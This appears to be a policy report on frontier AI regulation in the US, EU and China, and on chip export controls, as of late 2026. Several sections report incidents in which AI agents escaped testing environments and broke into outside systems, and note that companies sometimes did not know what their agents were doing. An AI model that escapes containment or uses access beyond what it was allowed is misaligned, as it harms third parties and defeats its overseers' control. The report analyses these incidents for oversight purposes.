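Congress can override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws.

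In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would face duties similar to those in the state laws and an outside audit every six months. Auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would license the auditors and receive $300 million over three years.

The audit and disclosure duties and the ban on state laws would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. This would avoid the worst outcome for safety, in which the ban outlasts the federal duties, but companies would also have reason to expect the rules to change again soon.

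Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft act, while trade unions and consumer groups objected to its limits on states. Its drafters split it into separate bills so that several committees could work on it at once. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the part introduced on 23 July was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contains the rules for the most capable models. Trahan is now rewriting that bill, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes.

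| Proposal | Stage by early December 2026 | What it would require | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | A draft, since split into separate bills | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits every six months | Would block state rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill that Trahan is rewriting | Risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews; the Commerce Secretary could suspend dangerous development | The rewritten version would displace only less strict state laws |
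| AI Kill Switch Act | A proposal that Representative Ted Lieu plans to pursue in the new Congress | The ability to shut systems down, and obedience to a federal shutdown order after certain catastrophic incidents | None mentioned in Crowell & Moring's summary |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | An outline of principles | Enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and prompt incident reports | Probably a minimum that states could exceed, like most Democratic proposals |

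Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model's development or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That would let the government act before release, which incident reports cannot do. The advantage of Cantwell's framework is that it expressly covers loss of control over autonomous agents, so it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

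Other proposals go further. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would require government checks before a model is used internally or released. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to break into secured systems, which some models already have. Depending on how the law combines its criteria, it might cover systems much less advanced than its name suggests.

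Several bills rely on lawsuits or technical standards. Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer whose AI caused harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person, and it would not displace state law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards for organisations that use agents. Liability could reach smaller developers that fall below a compute threshold, but victims would have to prove what caused the harm, and often only the developer has the evidence.

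### What the November election changed

From January 2027 Democrats will control the committees in both chambers, so they will be able to schedule hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. National Law Review reports that House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse for now, but from January the committees will be able to subpoena documents and testimony.

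New laws will be much harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a vote. With 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. They could change the Senate's rules with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take far more Republican votes. Democrats also disagree among themselves, with ideas ranging from NIST standards to a federal charter for AI companies like the ones for banks.

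A more promising route is to attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the defence budget. Public opinion may also change some Republican votes. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones.

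The election made a broad ban on state AI laws less likely and new state laws more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the US House and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of a single national rule argue that differing state laws would waste effort and slow American companies down. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned of falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If a company lost control of a model and someone died as a result, it would already have to notify New York within 72 hours, California within 15 days, and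 Illinois separately. If all fifty states wrote their own tests and forms, some requirements could conflict.

The burden of complying with the three state laws is modest so far, because the laws resemble one another and a company can meet their different deadlines by following the shortest one. The heaviest duties in California and New York also fall on large companies, which can afford lawyers.

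National governments have powers that no state can match. Federal agencies can test models using classified intelligence, control chip exports and negotiate with foreign governments. California also has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Voters in other states have no say in how California balances that income against safety, although its lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that it is still willing to act against these companies.

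The best argument for state rules is that they already exist, while Congress has stalled. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" for this reason. Similar laws in several states are also harder to undo than one federal rule, since a change of government in California would leave the New York and Illinois laws in force. Ziosi and her co-authors add that California's experience can give Congress evidence about which duties work.

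States can also correct their mistakes sooner than Congress can. In July 2026 the Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in SB 53's reporting duty, and by late November California had a draft law to close it. The FRONTIER Act had still not reached a vote in the House. A three-year federal ban would have stopped California from passing its law. Trahan's plan would displace only weaker state laws, so companies would still face some differences between states, but each state could respond to a danger that Congress had missed.

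## Binding rules in the EU and China

The European Union and China already have binding rules of the kind that Congress is still debating. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with additional duties for the most capable models. China requires many AI services to pass a security assessment before the public can use them. The two systems address different dangers, and neither clearly covers a model that its developer uses only in-house.

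### What a developer owes under the AI Act

The Act's duties for models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market. A provider in San Francisco or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris, and usually must also appoint a representative in the EU. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk.

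Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that a model will cross it. A developer that plans a 100-day training run of 5 × 10^25 operations at a steady pace will cross the threshold on day 20, but it knows this as soon as it settles on the plan, so the notice could be due before training begins. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

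The provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce its systemic risks. Under Article 55 of the Act, those risks can come from the model's development, release or use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

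If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also secure the model and the hardware that runs it. Once it has done this work, it can put the model on the market without official approval.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's FAQ. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

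Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training the safeguards out of an open-weight model takes far less than that, so a company that did this would usually not have a provider's duties.

### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details open, such as how thorough a risk assessment has to be. Independent experts filled in some of these in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

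The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, which defines risk levels for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework also states which levels the company will accept. The company runs lighter tests at set points during development and fuller ones before release, normally with help from independent evaluators. By the time of release, it must give the AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

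The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it injured anyone. California said OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, but the Code's wording seems to cover an attack like that.

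The Commission's list of August 2025 shows how the main developers responded.

| Response to the Code | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and more than a dozen smaller organisations |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and every other Chinese developer |

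Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to convince the AI Office of its compliance in another way. xAI must do the same for the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

A signatory largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, then tests its own model against that standard. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

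### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The AI Office also held informal compliance talks with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says the office expected to continue those talks after August 2026 and use formal powers where they fell short.

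The formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

| Power | What it allows | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | The Commission can demand documents and answers | Yes, since August |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | It can require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
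| Fines (Article 101) | It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | None |

A company with a turnover of $30 billion could face a fine of up to $900 million, 300 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. A university that gives its model away could face a fine of up to 15 million euros. Ignoring an information request can also lead to a fine.

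The EU's rules for evaluations are unusually strong. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show the company what they are testing. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. That should leave these experts under less pressure than American auditors to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

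In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm, for example to health or safety. This is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release in advance. But the Commission would have to know about the danger in time, and a provider can submit its model report as late as the day of release.

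Staffing may limit how often the Commission uses these powers. A few months before enforcement began, 40 of the 140 staff in its AI Office worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). If each evaluation required five people for a month, all 40 could evaluate about eight models at a time, but they also have to read reports, answer complaints and prepare legal cases. Outside experts can help, including the 60 members of the scientific panel, though they have other jobs.

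### What the Commission has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

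In one set of requests, on safety, the AI Office asked how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Another set of requests went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

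Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's figure for the copyright questions alone is more than 30, but that may be the total for both sets. Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The Commission sent no request to other developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

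Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the safety questions by November. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into outside systems. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

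Virkkunen's remarks reveal a weakness in any incident reporting system. She said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) gives a similar account). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however large the fine, so the duty to monitor models is at least as important as the duty to report.

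OpenAI and Anthropic sent their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

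The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Its July 2026 announcement on enforcement refers readers to its guidelines and codes but doesn't mention a list, though some unofficial websites claim that it has already published one. Until a list appears on the Commission's own pages, outsiders can only infer a model's status from compute estimates like Epoch AI's.

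### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The Act may not cover the summer's incidents, because the models were being tested when they escaped. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers who spoke to the press argued that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

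The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its use. That requirement would have little effect if the Act did not cover anything before release. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could also argue that the exemption protects only experiments inside a laboratory, and so does not cover an attack on another company's servers.

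The Act's introductory text supports both sides. Recital 97 excludes models used purely for research from the definition of a general-purpose model, but also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them.

The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe when the developer tested it, since the provider's duties had begun by then. It looks weaker for a model that nobody outside the company had used, and weakest for one that the developer never meant to sell. If the Commission loses on this point, the Act will still require developers to prepare for release, but the Commission won't be able to punish them for what a model did before release. Only the EU's courts can settle this, and that could take years.

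### Developers outside Europe

American developers have large European businesses and have mostly cooperated. Chinese developers are a better test of how far the Act reaches. The easiest duty to check is the requirement to publish a summary of training data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for these summaries at the start of August 2026.

AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that finding the summaries took a lot of manual work because companies had put them in obscure places. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the Act. The researchers found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. Most received a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness. No company named the specific websites it had crawled, although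 companies are asked to do so in the official template.

The researchers judged that another 20 models should have had a summary but did not. They found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei.

These numbers do not give a compliance rate. Google covers whole families of models with one summary, while Anthropic and Mistral publish one for each model, so 39 summaries may cover many more than 39 models. AIAL also calls its count of missing summaries preliminary. The search may have missed some summaries because they are so hard to find, and some gaps may be lawful. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL accepts that this could be allowed if Sol is built on Luna.

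The check also concerns a copyright duty, not a safety one. Companies send their risk assessments to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that skipped the summary also skipped the assessments. But a missing summary is a bad sign, because writing one is much easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities.

The Commission has had some success since then. Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies received questions in August, and any that were in the safety group had answered by early November. But answering a letter takes little effort, and an order to withdraw a model or give officials access to it would be a harder test.

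Withdrawal would hurt a company that sells access to European customers much more than a developer whose weights Europeans have already downloaded. If a developer's licence clearly excludes the EU, a European company that builds the model into a product anyway counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. The AI Office could easily enforce the rules against that company, but the company might know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

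Many Chinese models also seem to fall below 10^25 operations, according to the earlier compute estimates. The Commission would have to designate each one individually before it could require a risk assessment from its developer. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count in favour of designation.

### The exclusion for military and national-security use

The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a French company that sells the same model to banks and to the defence ministry must still meet the provider's duties for a model on the civilian market, but the AI Office cannot supervise the ministry's use of it. If the ministry fine-tunes a copy to attack foreign networks, that version is outside the Act, though the Act would apply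 if the police later used it to investigate ordinary crime.

A state laboratory that releases a public chatbot gets no exemption for being part of the state. The exclusion hardly matters for a foreign military laboratory, which would not be placing a model on the European market anyway.

### China's security assessment and filing

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

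If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider has to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this includes any general chatbot. The company first does the assessment, either itself or through an outside firm, and then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which examines the material and can test the service. The national CAC makes the final decision. Officials call the process a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch the service to the public without completing it.

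A technical document from 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, shows what the assessment involves. A company had to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and its model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of legitimate ones, which prevented companies from passing by having the model refuse everything.

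The 31 risks included political subversion, discrimination, theft of business secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. None specifically concerned weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. A model could therefore pass even if it was very good at breaking into computers, and a harmless model could fail for discussing Tiananmen Square.

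According to the CAC, 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, and the total passed 600 during 2025. Many of these services come from companies that adapted another developer's model. A product that only connects to an already filed model needs just a simpler registration with the provincial office. China has processed far more applications than the AI Office has sent letters, but most were for products without frontier capability.

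Chinese officials can order a company to correct a violation or suspend its service. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that lacked the required filing.

### Labels and human-like services

Since September 2025, China has required providers to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users about suspected AI content. The EU began to require similar labels in August 2026.

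Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, took effect in July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over if a user talked about suicide. It also proposed a security assessment once a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

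That threshold depends on a product's popularity rather than its model's abilities. This makes sense for emotional dependence, which grows with the number of users, but the threshold would not catch a dangerous model that only 50 engineers could use.

### Training and internal use in China

The 2023 measures require providers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. Officials can ask where the data came from. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model and use it for its own research indefinitely without filing.

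Another set of rules does apply to research. Since December 2023, Chinese institutions have had to conduct ethics reviews of certain science and technology projects. Outside experts must then re-examine some of these projects, including work on algorithms that could mobilise the public and on highly autonomous decision systems that affect health or safety. These reviews could cover a frontier model before its release. But the institution's own committee does the first review, and the rules set no tests for cyber or biological abilities.

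An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. It gives officials a basis for future rules but does not require developers to test their models. China's 2025 AI safety governance framework covers both loss of control over AI and AI's potential to help with weapons, which suggests officials take these dangers seriously, but the framework isn't binding.

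The Chinese government can also act without a published rule. It could instruct developers directly about a dangerous model, as it did about American investment in April 2026. Outsiders would probably not hear of such an instruction, so the government may have more control over China's developers than its written rules show.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Voluntary promises cover some of the risks that China's binding rules leave out. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and support research on frontier risks. They did not have to name a level of danger at which they would stop.

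Zhipu went further in May 2024, when it joined mostly Western companies at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks defining what level of risk was intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. MiniMax later made the same promises. Several American developers published frameworks by the deadline of February 2025, but Zhipu did not.

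The most detailed Chinese framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models in 2025 and reported that none had crossed a red line. The framework and tests show that China has the expertise, but the laboratory doesn't build the country's strongest models, and the companies that do are not required to use its framework.

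### Which developers have to answer in advance

The table compares what each regulator can require before a dangerous model is finished or in use.

| Developer | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic company that plans a public release | Must notify once it expects to cross 10^25 operations, and must assess risks; needs no approval | Must pass a security assessment and file before launch, mainly on content |
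| Foreign company that serves the local public | Has the same duties as a domestic one | Has to follow the same measures; officials can have the service blocked |
| Foreign company that publishes open weights | Has the same duties if the model has systemic risk, but nobody can recall the copies | Unclear unless someone offers the model as a public service |
| Company that uses its model only internally | Disputed, and probably nothing if it never plans to sell the model | Exempt from filing; may need an ethics review |
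| Foreign company with no local customers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Military laboratory | Nothing under the Act | Nothing under the 2023 measures, if it offers no public service |

China has firmer control over release, since its regulator, the CAC, can refuse a launch, while the European Commission normally acts only afterwards. But the EU's questions are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. If a Chinese company had a model that could attack power grids, it would have to explain this to the EU's AI Office if it offered the model in Europe and the model counted as having systemic risk, but it might never have to explain it to the CAC.

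Both regulators have little influence over models that aren't offered in their markets. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the CAC's power to block foreign services gives it no say in how those companies build their models. The Commission can question both companies because they want European customers, but it would lose most of that influence over a developer that kept its best model for internal use.

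Under the EU's rules, such a developer might have notified the Commission during training because it originally planned to release the model. In that case, the AI Office would at least know that the model existed. In China, the CAC would have no filing and would have to rely on what the developer or other parts of the state chose to tell it.

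## Controlling the supply of AI chips

Chip controls can affect developers that no AI law covers, because nearly all the companies that can design and make the best AI chips are in the United States or allied countries. Since 2022 the US government has used this position to slow AI development in China, but not to require safety tests from anyone.

### Why chips give a government leverage

Nvidia and a few other American companies design the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of nuclear-related equipment that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A rival supplier would need years to catch up, because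 advanced chip factories are slow to build and depend on the same few toolmakers.

American rules also cover many chips that never enter the United States. In 2020, for example, the Commerce Department extended its controls to any company that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

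How much this leverage matters depends on how many chips a developer needs. Suppose each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40 per cent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

There are 2,160 hours in 90 days, so the developer would need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. (The earlier estimate of 15,000 H100s for 100 days assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.)

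| Training run | Chip-hours | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 69 million | 32,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | 3,200 |
| Kimi K2.5, at Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 | 4 million | 1,900 |

A cluster of 32,000 H100s draws around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Such a cluster would be hard to hide and slow to replace. But a cluster of 2,000 or 3,000 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, where an outsider could easily overlook it.

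### The controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the machines used to make them. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained language models on the H800.

The department closed this gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size. They also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop buyers from sending chips on to China. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20.

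President Biden's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the whole world. It exempted 18 partner countries from licensing and limited how much computing power each company could send to most other countries. Officials would normally refuse licences for China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also restricted China's access to the weights of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, but the formal repeal came only in November 2026.

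Trump also began to trade access to chips for money and concessions. In July 2025 his administration lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In August it approved sales of the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the US government collecting a 25 per cent charge.

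### Licences for the H200

Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have considered each application to export H200 chips to China on its merits instead of refusing by default. The exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the product to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and military use remains prohibited.

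None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models the buyer trains. A buyer could meet all of them without testing its models for dangerous abilities.

In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The approved chips would be enough for 27 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. About 31 per cent of them were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

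But none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments of the H200 had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. Beijing may be part of the reason. *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Chinese officials considering limits on imports and a requirement that buyers also buy Chinese chips.

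### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether this covered such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The Commerce Department now maintains that these rentals have been illegal since 2023, although it had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export.

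The interim rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centres already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports.

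This limit is low enough to obstruct frontier training. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, though they could train a model the size of Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. A developer could also apparently use several data centres that are each below the limit, as long as the centres didn't share workloads.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress has not passed that law, so a data centre operator could argue in court that the department exceeded its powers.

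Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slowly existing controls can work. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At a rough price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but the Commerce Department waited until 23 November 2026 to add it to the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence. By then, newspapers had reported on ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless.

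The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which falls short of proof that chips reached China. It also listed six related companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

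### The defence bill

The Commerce Department can reverse its chip policy faster than most agencies can change their rules, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from having to propose a rule and take public comments first. Congress may now put some of the limits into statute by adding three bills to the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, to China and other countries of concern; limit remote access to advanced chips abroad |
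| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the inventory |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, first through talks with allies and then by applying American controls to their companies |

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker who needed to approve the bills did so on 3 December. But negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package. Its prospects are good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A year earlier, however, Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips.

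Eastland reports that the ban on chip sales would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues described a November version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Either version would be harder for a president to undo than the current rules. The section on remote access could also give the Commerce Department the authority that its November rule may lack.

The chip industry has called location tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection at the end of November, when it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can show where its chips are. But software may be easier to disable than a feature built into the chip.

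### What the controls have achieved

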